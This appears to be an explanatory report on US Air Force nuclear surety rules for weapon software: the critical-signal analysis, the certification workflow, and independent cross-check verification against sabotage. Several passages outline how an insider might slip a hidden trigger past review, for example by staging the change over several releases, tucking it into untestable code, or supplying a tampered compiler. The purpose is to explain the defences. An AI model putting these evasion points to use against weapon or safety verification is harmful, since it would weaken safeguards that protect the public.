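# Nuclear surety certification and two-person integrity for weapon software changes, and their use for autonomous military and police AI

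## What is nuclear surety, and why does it cover software?

Nuclear surety is the programme of rules, design requirements and checks that the United States uses to keep its nuclear weapons safe, secure, reliable and under authorised control. It covers software because anyone who changes the code of a weapon already in service changes what every copy of that weapon does, without needing physical access to any of them. A saboteur who can alter the next software release only has to wait for maintenance crews to install it, rather than get past the guards at each site and tamper with one weapon at a time. The same is true of any armed machine that runs on software, including autonomous drones and police robots, which is why the nuclear rules are of interest outside the nuclear forces.

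When the Department of Defense reissued the US surety standards in December 2024, an official acknowledged in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that they had "not substantively changed" since they were introduced in 1960. The department said it was changing them because it relied increasingly on digital technology. The programme already covered software by 1996, when the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* required the armed services to certify computer hardware, firmware and software before using them in nuclear operations.

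The detailed rules for the Air Force are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual that the service amended in August 2022. It binds every organisation that designs, develops, modifies, evaluates, operates or acquires an Air Force nuclear weapon system. Specialists met in June 2025 to rewrite it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). The service expected to publish the new text later that year, so some requirements in the 2022 text may not last. The Army and the Navy have their own surety programmes.

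### The four standards

Everything in the manual derives from four short standards, which the Department of Defense sets for all the services. In plain words:

- A nuclear weapon that is in an accident, or that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear yield. The Air Force draws the line at the energy of four pounds of TNT.
- Nobody may deliberately prearm, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
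- Nothing may prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon inadvertently, in normal conditions or in any credible abnormal ones.
- Nuclear weapons must have adequate security.

Each standard calls for "positive measures". A positive measure is a design feature, rule or procedure that actively prevents a forbidden event, so it is not enough to argue that the event is improbable. The Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, gives examples in its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026): checks on safety switches, administrative procedures, limits on the design of electrical equipment, and physical restraints built into facilities and transport equipment. The department wants engineers to remove a hazard outright if they can, then to use engineered barriers, preferably passive ones, and to rely on procedures only where engineering cannot do the job. For its own work on nuclear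 explosives, it normally wants two independent positive measures against each credible route to an unintended detonation, so that the second still holds if the first fails.

Positive measures give "acceptable assurance" but never absolute assurance, according to the Department of Defense's *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996), and the current policy defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event. The Department of Energy limits the chance of premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Such limits suit components that fail at random, but they help much less against a person who deliberately plants a fault and chooses when it will act. The department has a separate programme against this kind of subversion, which covers both digital and mechanical parts.

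Software has also led the Department of Defense to rewrite the security standard. The older wording, still in the Air Force manual, required "adequate security" under a separate policy on protecting nuclear weapons. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) replaced it with a requirement to prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised arming, launch or release.

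The change may be weaker than it looks. It takes effect only after officials issue new implementing rules and the services revise theirs. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), signed that January, still lists a 2014 Defense Department manual as the one it implements. The 2024 policy's glossary also still defines access as close physical proximity to a weapon. A programmer in a contractor's office has no access in that sense, even if he can change the code, so any coverage of a malicious update has to come from the words "unauthorized actions."

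### From human intent to the weapon

The standards forbid certain outcomes, but much of the software in a bomber or missile system could never cause them. To identify the software that could, the Air Force uses the concept of a critical signal, which is an action or message that helps ready, launch, release or make safe a nuclear weapon. The signal begins with human intent, meaning an authorised person's action, and ends when something happens at the weapon. In between, it can cross many processors, data buses and separate programs, often as just a call from one program to another or a message on a digital bus.

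The Department of the Air Force distinguishes seven types.

| Critical signal | What it does |
|---|---|
| Authorise | Enters the code that permits use of the weapon, through a permissive action link (a device that blocks arming or launch until it receives the right code) or a similar mechanism |
| Prearm | Gives the first consent at the start of a nuclear mission, which the crew can still reverse |
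| Launch | Starts the rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon |
| Release | Separates the weapon from an aircraft |
| Arm | Readies the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system |
| Navigation validation | Validates the location of the target before the system enables the fuze, and protects the targeting data |
| Safing | Puts the weapon into a state in which the final irreversible action no longer causes a nuclear detonation |

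Software can endanger a weapon by creating or passing on a signal that no authorised person wanted, or by failing to send the safing command, which makes the weapon safe. The rules allow a weapon system to make itself safe without a person's command, but not to ready itself, because the Air Force regards the human intent behind safing as implicit. The system should send the safing command when the operator withdraws consent. It should also do so automatically when it detects a failure that could disturb the critical signals, or when its situation changes so that a detonation would go against what people intended.

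Some of the positive measures against these dangers are software. The program must track the weapon system's state, allow only permitted changes of state, and respond safely to faults in hardware or code. An update that weakened one of these checks would remove a barrier even if the update itself sent no signal.

In navigation validation, whether software needs nuclear safety certification can depend on where the Air Force considers the path to begin. The software aircrews use to plan a mission doesn't need certification, because the operator establishes human intent later, by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. In effect, the Air Force relies on the operator to notice if the planning software has produced the wrong target.

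### Which software is critical

Software is nuclear critical if it can affect a critical signal or block a command to make the weapon safe. A component on the signal's path is in this class only if it can interpret the signal, or alter it in a way that would wrongly set off a critical function or keep the system from returning to a safe state. The ability to alter the signal does not count if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact, valid and from the right source.

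The manual's example is a component that relays a prearm signal and converts it from one digital form to another. If the signal is encrypted and the component cannot read its contents, the component could garble the message but could not change it into a different meaningful one. The Air Force concludes that such a relay has no safety impact on the signal.

The example works because it uses a prearm signal. If a relay garbles or drops that signal, the weapon stays as it was, which is safe. But if the same relay dropped a safing command, the weapon would stay ready. Encryption would not prevent this, because a program can discard a message it cannot read. Under the Air Force's definition, the relay would still count as nuclear critical if nothing else ensured that the safing command got through.

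The definition gives designers a reason to keep the critical part small. Encryption can remove a relay from the critical part, and so can separation in memory. Two programs that share memory can interfere with one another, so the manual recommends running them on different single-core processors or under an operating system that strictly separates them. Running them on two cores of one chip is generally not enough, because the cores tend to share memory and cache. The program office, which manages the weapon system, must also design it so that the components that affect critical signals need as few updates as possible.

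To show where the boundary runs, the program office must trace every critical signal from human intent to the weapon. The analysis must list every component in between, what each could do to the signal, and what protects the signal from it. Officials use this analysis to determine which signals, if any, a proposed software change might affect, and therefore what kind of checks the change needs before it can be certified.

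"Software" has a broad meaning in the manual. It includes scripts, external parameters, configuration files and data files as well as ordinary programs. It also includes programmable chips, whose logic engineers write in a description language much as they write code, and custom chips with the logic fixed in the hardware, because these technologies share many of the threats and safety concerns of software. This breadth is sensible because changing a number in a settings file can alter what a weapon does as surely as changing a line of code, and a rule limited to code would miss that change. The manual also covers test equipment that checks components that handle critical signals or the connection between an aircraft or missile and its warhead. It also covers programs that only exchange data with software of this kind, at least for retesting.

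Control software for systems in the buildings that house the weapons may be exempt from the safety criteria if it is built into a commercial component and nobody can modify it without the manufacturer's authorisation, if it has been on the market for at least five years, or if its failure could not harm safety under the four standards. The program office should still describe the software and give its reason for leaving it out.

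### The bodies involved

The program office, the Air Force office that acquires and maintains a weapon system, is responsible for meeting the manual's requirements. It names the developer, who writes the software. If the Safety Center requires an independent verifier, the program office names that too, choosing an organisation separate from the developer in management, finances and technical work. The verifier sends its final report directly to the Safety Center.

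The Air Force Safety Center decides which requirements apply, approves the verifier and its plan, and grants or withdraws nuclear safety design certification. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* says the Air Force has delegated authority over the safety and surety of its nuclear weapon systems to the centre. It also quotes the head of the centre's weapons division promising program offices compliance "without slowing you down", which suggests the pressure on any certifier whose customers have weapons to field. The centre is independent of the program office but is part of the Air Force.

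The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center manages the wider certification programme, which also covers people, procedures and units. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires the Safety Center to report each certified item, with any restrictions on its use, to the Nuclear Weapons Center for entry in the Master Nuclear Certification List. Personnel may use only that list to confirm that equipment or software is certified. The same instruction sets out the two-person concept, which forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or a certified critical component.

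Two agencies outside the Air Force certify the software in equipment they supply. The National Security Agency, which makes and protects government codes, certifies its own software, such as keys, codes and algorithms, and the Department of Energy does the same for its own. The Air Force accepts their findings without doing its own certification only if the software runs under the conditions in which the agency qualified it, including the same type of processor, clock rate, operating system and compiler (the program that translated the code). If Energy Department software has to run on hardware that the Air Force maintains, the program office must start a new certification.

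### Update authority

Update authority is the power to decide which software runs on systems already in the field. It is separate from the power to order an attack. Department of Defense policy states that the President is the sole authority for the use of US nuclear weapons, but changing software does not require a launch order.

No single body has full authority to update the software in the Air Force's nuclear systems. The program office comes closest because it fields the software and controls its configuration, but it needs certification from the Safety Center. The Safety Center can refuse, but it does not write or install the code. An engineer who wanted to hide a function in a missile's software would have to deceive or recruit people in several organisations.

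The standards protect the chain of command from people who would act without its approval, but they do not restrict a leader who lawfully controls those organisations from giving that approval. The standard against deliberate launch makes an exception for competent authority, and the policy defines deliberate unauthorised use as use that the proper command authority has not approved.

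## What must a software change pass before it reaches a nuclear weapon system?

Before Air Force crews may use changed software in nuclear operations, several offices must agree in writing that it is fit for that use. These include the program office, the Safety Center, the Nuclear Weapons Center and the command that operates the weapon system. That command decides whether its people are ready.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) lays out the steps a software change must go through before it reaches a nuclear weapon system. The Air Force last amended this instruction on 17 March 2026, mainly to update references and add a tool for submitting and tracking applications. The amended text still cites a 2016 instruction for the details of safety design certification, although the Department of the Air Force replaced that instruction in 2020.

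### What the Air Force certifies

Certification has two parts. Design certification covers the equipment, the software and the written procedures, and the program manager has to obtain and maintain it. It has four components:

- Compatibility means that the aircraft or missile and the nuclear weapon work together physically and electrically. The Nuclear Weapons Center certifies this.
- Nuclear safety design means that the hardware and software meet the Air Force's safety criteria. The Safety Center certifies this.
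- Weapon system safety rules are operating restrictions that keep the system within the four surety standards. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment approves them.
- Technical orders are the instructions that crews and maintainers follow. The agency that manages them must confirm that they are complete, accurate and safe.

Operational certification covers people and units. The operating command trains its personnel in the mission and in nuclear surety, and certifies them under a programme that assesses their reliability. The unit must then earn a "Ready" rating in an initial nuclear surety inspection. The Air Force certifies the weapon system as a whole once the first unit passes. Each later unit that receives the new or modified system needs its own inspection before it is considered nuclear capable.

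A change may need only some of these components. A correction to a maintenance program, for example, might need a safety design review and a revised technical order but no new training.

### How a change moves through the process

The program manager starts the process with an impact statement, which describes the change and estimates its effect on each part of the certification. The Department of the Air Force requires the statement to include the critical signal analysis if the change involves components on the path of a critical signal, or components that connect to them. The program manager must submit the statement at least 45 days before asking contractors for proposals or reaching an equivalent milestone.

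The Nuclear Weapons Center sends the statement to the "process owners", the offices responsible for each component of certification. They do not have to accept the program manager's estimate. According to an older edition of the compatibility standard, the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*, they review every area of certification, including those the statement did not flag. If none of them sees a need for action, the Nuclear Weapons Center issues a "no impact" letter and closes the case. Otherwise it draws up a basic list of tasks, which the program manager expands into a certification requirements plan. The process owners must sign the plan and any revisions to it.

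During execution, the program office does the work in the plan and submits its evidence to the Safety Center in a document called a Nuclear Surety Evaluation. The other offices certify their own parts. The table lists the documents in order.

| Document | Who issues or signs it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | Program manager | The change may affect certification |
| "No impact" letter | Nuclear Weapons Center, after the process owners' review | The change needs no certification work |
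| Certification requirements plan | Program manager writes it, process owners sign it, Nuclear Weapons Center approves it | What the program office must do, and when |
| Compatibility statement or letter | Nuclear Weapons Center | The system works properly with the weapon |
| Safety design certification letter | Safety Center | The design meets the safety criteria |
| Safety rules approval | Under Secretary of Defense approves, Safety Center passes on the approval | The operating restrictions are adequate |
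| Technical order approval | Technical order management agency | The written procedures are complete and safe |
| Operational certification letter | Operating command | The first unit is ready |
| Certification summary | Commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center | The program office has met every condition in the plan |
| Release authorisation | Operating command | The program manager may send the software to units |

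Any office that the plan requires to sign can stop the change by not signing. The operating command has two chances to stop it. It decides which parts of operational certification the change requires, and the U.S. Air Force standard advised it to consult the Safety Center on whether a new inspection was necessary. It can also refuse to release software that every other office has approved, or release it only with restrictions.

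Once the command agrees, the program manager sends the software to units under a time compliance technical order, an instruction to make a one-time modification. The system then enters sustainment, during which the process owners watch for anything that could affect its certification. The next change starts with a new impact statement.

The process is probably weakest at the start, because formal review begins only when the program manager or the operating command recognises that a change could affect certification. Others may catch a wrong judgement. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023), the Safety Center reviews modifications to determine whether they affect surety, and commanders must also evaluate proposed modifications. But they can only review changes they know about, so an insider who persuaded colleagues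 that a change was routine might avoid most of the later checks.

The U.S. Air Force instruction gives no figure for how long certification takes or what it costs, but it directs planners to identify both as early as possible, while they are setting the requirements for a system.

### When the safety rules must change

Units may not carry out any nuclear operation without approved safety rules. A software change may require new rules if it significantly alters the system's design or mission, including the plan for how the force will use the system. Removing a safeguard on which the current rules depend would probably count as such a change, but most corrections to existing code would not.

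The Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group studies the question and proposes the rules. Four of its six permanent voting members represent Air Force commands and headquarters offices, one represents the Department of Energy, and one represents the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Defense Department body that deals with weapons of mass destruction. The chair comes from the Safety Center and votes only to break a tie. Other organisations, such as the Navy and the National Security Agency, vote on subjects within their responsibilities.

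The group also reviews studies of how someone might launch a weapon without authority and considers ways to prevent it. It stays in session until its voting members approve a report. The Air Force's Chief of Safety then approves a package of proposed rules, and the Under Secretary of Defense approves the rules themselves. Even the long-term storage rules issued in December 2024 can change only through this procedure (U.S. Air Force, 2024).

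The Under Secretary's approval gives an official outside the Air Force a veto over the rules only. If the group finds the existing rules adequate, the Safety Center reports this to the Nuclear Weapons Center and the change goes ahead under those rules. The group's study does not replace safety design certification, which the Safety Center decides separately.

The group publishes a five-year forecast of its studies and updates it twice a year. If a change needs a study, the program office has to fit the study into this schedule, and the requirements plan must include the date by which the office needs the rules.

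### Which checks the code needs

The Safety Center can call for three types of check on the software. The strictest is Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), in which an independent verifier looks for deliberate sabotage as well as error. In a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), an independent verifier confirms that the software meets the safety rules but does not search for sabotage. Regression testing checks that existing functions still work after a change, and the developer may do it.

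The guidelines of the Department of the Air Force sort software by what it does and where it runs.

| What the software does, or what has changed | Check |
|---|---|
| Starts, affects or validates a critical signal, or can block a safing command | NSCCA |
| Shares memory or a programmable chip with software that can affect a critical signal | NSCCA |
| Has sole responsibility for security, or for protecting the weapon from abnormal conditions, with no human involved | NSCCA |
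| Contributes to security or protection from abnormal conditions, together with a human | NSATE |
| Carries targeting data within the aircraft or missile | NSATE |
| Provides navigation information, with some exceptions | NSATE |
| Passes on critical signals or safing commands, and engineers wrote it specifically for the weapon system | NSATE |
| Tests important components, or prevents unauthorised signals during a test | NSATE |
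| Loads critical software that has no approved protection against tampering | NSATE |
| Has changed and might affect critical software through an unexpected interaction | Regression testing |
| Is critical software that developers have rebuilt without changing the source code | Regression testing |
| Passes on a protected critical signal that it cannot interpret | Regression testing |

A single release can need more than one of these checks, because developers may have changed several components. The Safety Center may also require regression testing when a series of changes could together affect a critical signal, even if the software has never needed certification. Without this testing, a saboteur could spread a harmful change across several releases that each looked harmless.

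The guidelines leave room for judgement. Relay software written specially for a bomber, which carries an encrypted signal it cannot decrypt, fits both the NSATE row and the regression testing row. Navigation software does not need an NSATE if the system combines at least two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as inertial navigation and radar. But the program that combines them would most likely need an NSCCA, because it affects the check on the target's location.

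The guidelines appear to exempt test software from an NSATE if an update changes only the limits of a test. This exception looks too generous, because even a slightly looser limit could let a component with a serious fault pass. The program office must at least record its reasons for leaving out the NSATE.

### Three changes to a bomber

Suppose a bomber's software responds late when the crew withdraws consent to prearm a weapon, and a programmer corrects the code that sends the prearm signal. Although the correction is small and makes the aircraft safer, it still needs an NSCCA because the code starts a critical signal. The verifier must analyse the changed lines and every component that connects to the modified software.

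The process owners would probably also ask for a compatibility check. The Nuclear Weapons Center and the Department of Energy, through Sandia National Laboratories, decide whether to test the aircraft's equipment for monitoring and controlling its nuclear weapons. The technical order agency would approve the instructions for installing the fix. If the crew's procedures stayed the same, the safety rules probably would too, and the operating command might decide that nobody needed retraining. The Safety Center could then issue its letter, and the commander of the Nuclear Weapons Center could sign the summary.

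The second change is a new map display that runs on its own processor. Physical separation removes one reason for an NSCCA, since the map cannot interfere with critical software through shared memory. It does not settle the matter, because the map could still send data to other components:

- If the map only shows the crew where the aircraft is, and sends nothing to critical software, the Safety Center might find no impact or ask for regression testing.
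- If the crew can use the map to enter a target, and the map passes the coordinates to the weapon system, it carries targeting data and needs at least an NSATE.
- If the map also validates the target's location before the system enables the fuze, it validates a critical signal and needs an NSCCA.

A bomber must also have a dedicated display, or a fixed area of a larger one, that shows the status of its nuclear weapons. A map that covered this area would break the rule even if it never sent a message to another component. If the design kept the map properly isolated, the Air Force could later allow frequent updates to it without certifying each one.

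In the third change, a developer rebuilds critical code with a new compiler but leaves the source code unchanged. Two guidelines seem to apply. One calls for regression testing and evidence that the result is identical to the certified version when developers rebuild critical software without changing its source code. The other calls for an NSCCA when they rebuild such software with changed development tools.

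The second guideline fits this case better. A new compiler usually translates the same source code into different machine instructions, so the developer could not show that the result was identical. The first guideline fits a rebuild with the old tools, for example after someone changes another program in the same package. The program office should therefore expect an NSCCA that focuses on the effects of the new compiler.

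The compiler does not need certification, but the Safety Center may reject a tool or supplier based on threat information. Verifiers should confirm that the development tools stay consistent between software versions, so the program office would presumably have to justify switching compilers.

### Complete releases and certified configurations

The Department of the Air Force discourages program offices from submitting a "partial" release, meaning one with known defects that may need correction before certification. An office might submit one to get most of its software approved early and fix the rest later. The Safety Center may reject such a release, particularly if it has a known nuclear safety problem.

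The Safety Center certifies the release as a whole. A component that is safe by itself may become unsafe when it shares a processor with another, so approving finished parts separately would not show that the whole release is safe. The manual warns program offices that a partial submission will not save time. They may still deliver software in stages during development, as long as they submit the complete final version.

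After certification, the program office may field only the certified configuration, the exact version that the Safety Center approved. Verifiers can confirm this by comparing the fielded and approved versions bit for bit. Without this rule, a developer could submit clean code for certification and send units something else. The rule also prohibits well-meant last-minute corrections, because even a one-line repair creates a version that nobody has verified.

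The U.S. Air Force allows program managers to release an item before its nuclear certification is complete if units need it for training or conventional missions. A bomber could therefore fly conventional missions with software that is not yet certified for nuclear ones. Before a nuclear mission, the unit would have to wait for the certification or go back to a certified version.

### Deviations

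A program office that cannot meet a requirement in the software manual, or is unsure whether it can, should apply for a deviation. If it proposes other safeguards in place of a safety design requirement, the Department of the Air Force requires an estimate of the remaining risk. The estimate combines an event's severity with its probability over the system's lifetime, and the probability scale runs from one in ten to one in a trillion.

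The Air Force normally sorts risks into four categories: low, medium, serious and high. For nuclear weapons it adds "very high", "extreme" and "existential". The estimate for a deviation must show that the total risk is no greater than "high". Major commands manage the acceptance of risks up to that level. This limit may not be absolute, because the instruction also provides a route for greater risks through the Surety Group to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

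These estimates, like the Department of Energy's limits on accidental detonation, are of little use against an insider. Officials might grant a deviation because an accident is very unlikely, and a saboteur could then exploit the missing safeguard.

### Defects and the certification list

During an NSCCA or NSATE, the verifier must write a discrepancy report for every error it finds in the release's design, code or documentation. The Safety Center or its delegate judges whether each error affects safety, and the developer must correct or mitigate those that do. The Safety Center can certify software that still has known errors if it decides they do not affect safety. Reports of apparent sabotage must go directly to the Safety Center.

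Once the software is in service, units report nuclear safety deficiencies under the code name Dull Sword. Program managers and process owners check these reports and inspection results for signs of problems. If they find that the system needs a modification, the process returns to the identification phase and someone must write a new impact statement.

The Master Nuclear Certification List labels each item "Design" or "Nuclear". An item labeled "Design" has its design certification but has not completed operational certification, so units may not use it in nuclear operations. Units may use items labeled "Nuclear" in those operations, subject to any restrictions in the entry. The program manager must make sure that any restrictions from the Safety Center also appear in the technical orders.

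The U.S. Air Force can restrict an item from use with nuclear weapons at any time and for any reason, including damage or unauthorised modification. The item stays certified, and the list identifies it individually, for instance by serial number. This works well for a damaged loading vehicle, but a software fault is present in every copy, so a restriction would have to cover the whole version. Units might then have no usable software unless an earlier version was still certified. The passage on restrictions does not name the official who decides.

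Removal from the list is mostly administrative. Anyone with access can ask the administrators to remove an obsolete item. The administrators ask the commands that use the item to agree, delete it at the next routine update and archive a record of it. Decertification, in which the Air Force withdraws its approval, is a separate procedure.

The Nuclear Weapons Center updates the list on the last working day of each month, and can make urgent updates at other times. Units must review the changes at least once a month. A unit that checks only monthly could miss an urgent restriction for several weeks unless someone warns it directly.

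## How does independent verification search for sabotage as well as error?

In most software testing, engineers look for honest mistakes. In a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the independent verifier must also consider that a programmer may have deliberately hidden a function from ordinary tests. The verifier reads the source code, writes its own tests and does not show them to the developer. It then rebuilds the program with tools it obtained itself and checks that the result matches the delivered software bit for bit. Rules on management, hiring and secrecy make it harder for one person to corrupt both the code and the check.

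### Where the method came from

*Software Validation Study* (Brosius, 1973) examined how engineers developed and tested the software of Minuteman III, a land-based nuclear missile, between 1967 and 1972. Brosius worked for Autonetics, the contractor that wrote the missile's onboard software, so he was assessing his own company. He listed about 40 changes and problems and traced 13 of them in detail, from the first requirement to the finished program. He concluded that the testing of the program itself lacked structure and clear objectives and was only "marginally adequate" for the needs of the time. Engineers relied heavily on tests of the whole missile system.

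The study was about cost, development time and quality, not sabotage, but the weaknesses Brosius found would also have helped a saboteur. Programmers wrote in machine language, the numeric instructions that a computer executes directly, and because memory was short, the program had few separable parts. Such code would have been hard for an outsider to review, and tests without set objectives could not show that it did only what was intended.

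By August 1987 the Air Force had a regulation specifically for this kind of software, AFR 122-9. PPI's *USAF Standards*, a training company's catalogue, gives its title as "The Nuclear Surety Design Certification Program for Nuclear Weapon Software and Firmware". *Air Force Nuclear Safety Certification Program* (1994) replaced it and required an NSCCA for critical software. The 1994 instruction does not give the method's origin, so a direct link to Minuteman's testing problems is only a guess.

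The instruction required the verifier to check the software against the design criteria and to address ways someone might use it to launch a weapon without authority. The second requirement connects NSCCA to a broader study, the unauthorised launch analysis.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) defines an unauthorised launch as the deliberate launch or release, except by jettison, of a nuclear missile or bomb before execution of an emergency war order. Analysts examine the entire weapon system, including launch platforms and support equipment, and ask what people could do to defeat its safeguards. They normally begin as soon as they have enough design data and update the analysis when the system changes. Only people with a strict need to know may see the reports, presumably because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker.

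The department has a separate inadvertent launch analysis for accidents. It usually relies on probability estimates or fault trees, which work backwards from an event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts studying deliberate launch may also use numbers, but they have to imagine what a determined insider would try as well.

The two kinds of work informed each other. An engineer proposing a modification was supposed to review the existing launch analyses to see whether the change introduced any part that the U.S. Air Force should treat as critical. If a launch analysis showed that someone could misuse a piece of software, the NSCCA verifier had to rule out or reduce that threat through its own analysis and testing.

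Descriptions of NSCCA have not always mentioned sabotage. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A* describes its purpose as ensuring that a program performs its critical functions correctly and has no "unintended functions" that could violate nuclear safety. The Department of the Air Force's current manual explicitly includes the search for sabotage.

### How the three checks differ

The table compares NSCCA with the two less demanding checks, Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) and regression testing, under the current manual.

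| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that the software does what the safety rules require and nothing that could violate them | Show that the software does what the safety rules require | Show that a change has not disturbed critical signals or safing commands |
| Who does it | Independent verifier | Independent verifier | Developer, or another organisation that the program office names |
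| Test procedures | Verifier writes its own, aimed at sabotage and unintended actions | Verifier may use the developer's | Developer's |
| Compiler and other tools | Verifier obtains them separately | Verifier obtains them separately | Shared |
| Laboratories | Shared only at different times, with a justification and government-approved oversight | Shared only at different times | Shared |
| Security | Special measures against sabotage of the analysis itself | Industry standard | Industry standard |
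| Records of software versions | Protected so that nobody can forge an entry or deny making one | Industry standard | Industry standard |

NSCCA and NSATE have the same rules on management and staff. They differ mainly in how far the verifier may rely on the developer. An NSATE verifier who reuses the developer's test procedures misses whatever those procedures miss. That risk is tolerable if the developer is honest, but a dishonest developer could write procedures that avoid the code he wanted to hide.

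In regression testing, the developer retests its own work, so it offers little protection against a malicious developer. The Department of the Air Force therefore considers it appropriate only when the nuclear code has not changed and the Safety Center has independently judged that the other software changes are unlikely to affect nuclear functions. The tests should focus on the interfaces between the changed software and the critical software, because tests of the whole system may miss errors there.

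### Inside an NSCCA

The verifier starts from the certification requirements plan, which lists the safety rules that apply to the software. From these rules it derives nuclear safety objectives, which are broad goals, and then nuclear safety requirements, which are specific enough to check. It must trace every rule to at least one requirement and every requirement back to a rule. The verifier may submit its plan in parts for the Safety Center's approval.

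Suppose one objective is that a bomber's crew can always withdraw consent to prearm a weapon. The verifier could derive several requirements from the Department of the Air Force's design rules. A single human action must be enough to withdraw consent. The software must then cancel the prearm signal in time and try to send the safing command, even if the weapon is about to lose power. It must also give that command priority over every other type of message.

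An NSATE verifier could stop after showing that the software did all this. In an NSCCA, the verifier must also show that the software performs its functions only when authorised, and does nothing else. For example, one requirement might be that only the crew's own action can make the software assemble the prearm signal.

Testing alone cannot prove this. An article in War on the Rocks explains that even very small programs have too many possible states to test them all. A program with only 64 bits of memory can be in about 18 billion billion states, and testing a billion of them every second would take more than 580 years. If a saboteur made a hidden function wait for one particular 64-bit number, a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of triggering it.

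The verifier must therefore read the source code, where a comparison with a strange number may be obvious. The Department of the Air Force wants all source code to be intelligible and easy to audit, including code generated by another program. Neural networks do not meet this condition. The verifier may also use models and documentation, but not as its only evidence.

Several design rules make this reading easier. The lowest-level components that start or pass on a critical signal must have no other purpose, so extra instructions in them should stand out. The software must not modify its own instructions while it runs. It also must not store the pattern for the prearm signal in a directly usable form, so a hidden function could not just look up the pattern and send it. A saboteur would have to build the pattern in some disguised way or capture it when the crew acted.

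The software must also contain no unused code. To check this, engineers can run tests while recording which statements the computer executes. A statement that never runs may be left over from an earlier version, or it may belong to a function that runs only when triggered. But the developer is allowed to keep some code that nobody can test, such as the handling of rare errors, if it documents the reason, and a saboteur could hide something there. He could also make a formula slightly wrong, so that it runs in every test but may give a dangerous result for only one combination of inputs.

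The verifier also assembles its own copy of the tool chain, which is the compiler and other programs that turn source code into software the weapon system can run. The developer should hand over only what the verifier needs to reproduce the development environment, and the verifier should get everything else from the original supplier. Otherwise a corrupt engineer could leave the source code clean and give the verifier an altered compiler or a test program that always reported success. The verifier must keep the source code, tools and procedures in a secure system that reliably records who changed what.

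For the final analysis, the verifier runs the production software on hardware equivalent to the real equipment, or on an emulation or simulation that it can demonstrate is equivalent. According to the manual, running software is more likely than inspecting it to reveal abnormal behaviour, particularly in complex systems. For example, a fault might depend on the exact timing of two processors and never appear on a programmer's workstation.

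The verifier must run its normal tests on data that represent real operations. These data help it find mistakes that would affect a crew on a mission, but they are poor for finding a trigger, because a saboteur would choose one that does not occur in ordinary use. The verifier therefore also needs unusual inputs to look for triggers. The manual recommends fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, but it does so as a way to help find unused code.

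Finally, the verifier compiles the source code again and compares the result with the program the developer delivered. If the files do not match directly, the verifier can disassemble them, turning the machine instructions back into a readable form, and compare the contents. A match shows that the delivered program came from the source code the verifier read.

The comparison works only if the same source code and tools produce the same program every time. Many compilers insert the date or the names of local folders into the files they produce, so two builds may differ even when nobody has tampered with them. The Department of the Air Force requires Ada, C or C++ for new application software, with limited exceptions. It also prohibits just-in-time compilation, which translates parts of the program while it runs and may do so differently each time.

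In 1994 the U.S. Air Force required the verifier to compare, under the two-person rule, the software it had analysed with the software the operating command had received. The current paragraph on this comparison refers to the software the developer delivered, and does not mention two people. The older comparison would also have exposed changes made after delivery. Another rule now covers this gap by allowing the program office to field only the certified configuration.

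A custom chip has no program file to compare, so the verifier must show that the finished chip is logically equivalent to the engineers' source description. The Department of the Air Force calls for more sophisticated methods for these chips because someone could add logic after the developer sends the design to the factory.

### What each independence rule is for

The verifier must be independent of the developer in management, funding and technical work. The two may not belong to the same company or government organisation. If both are within government, their lowest common superior must be the commander of a major command (one of the Air Force's largest divisions) or the director of an agency. This prevents a middle manager with a deadline, or something to hide, from giving orders to both teams, though their common superior still can.

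Financial independence matters because a verifier that depended on the developer for work could lose income by finding faults. The program office can still influence the verifier, since it selects the verifier with the Safety Center's approval and has its own schedule to meet. The verifier reports directly to the Safety Center, which partly offsets this influence because the program office cannot rewrite the findings first.

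Former verifiers may not join the developer's team for three years or the time between the last two official releases, whichever is longer. The rule helps keep knowledge of the tests from the developer and makes it harder for a developer to reward a lenient verifier with a job. It applies only to the same development program, so the contractor can still hire the person for other work.

The Department of the Air Force sets no matching waiting period for moves from the developer to the verifier. A programmer could apparently make that move and might then check his own code. The general requirement for technical independence should prevent this, but an explicit ban would be better.

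Everyone in the verifier's organisation must sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers its requirements, procedures, processes and methods. Inspectors can confirm from employment records that people signed, but not that they kept the information secret. The agreement mainly prevents signers from claiming they didn't know the information was secret, and gives the government grounds to act against anyone who discloses it.

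The verifying organisation as a whole must also keep its plans, methods and configurations from the developer. A saboteur who knew which inputs the verifier used could write code that behaved well for exactly those inputs. Error reports should not let the developer work out which procedure found the error either. This makes repairs harder, because programmers usually want to know how to reproduce a fault. A saboteur can still learn from each report that the verifier can detect that kind of fault.

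The verifier also works without seeing the developer's procedures for finding sabotage at first. The manual appears to let the program office share them after the verifier has written its own. If the verifier saw them earlier, it might concentrate on the same places and overlook the rest.

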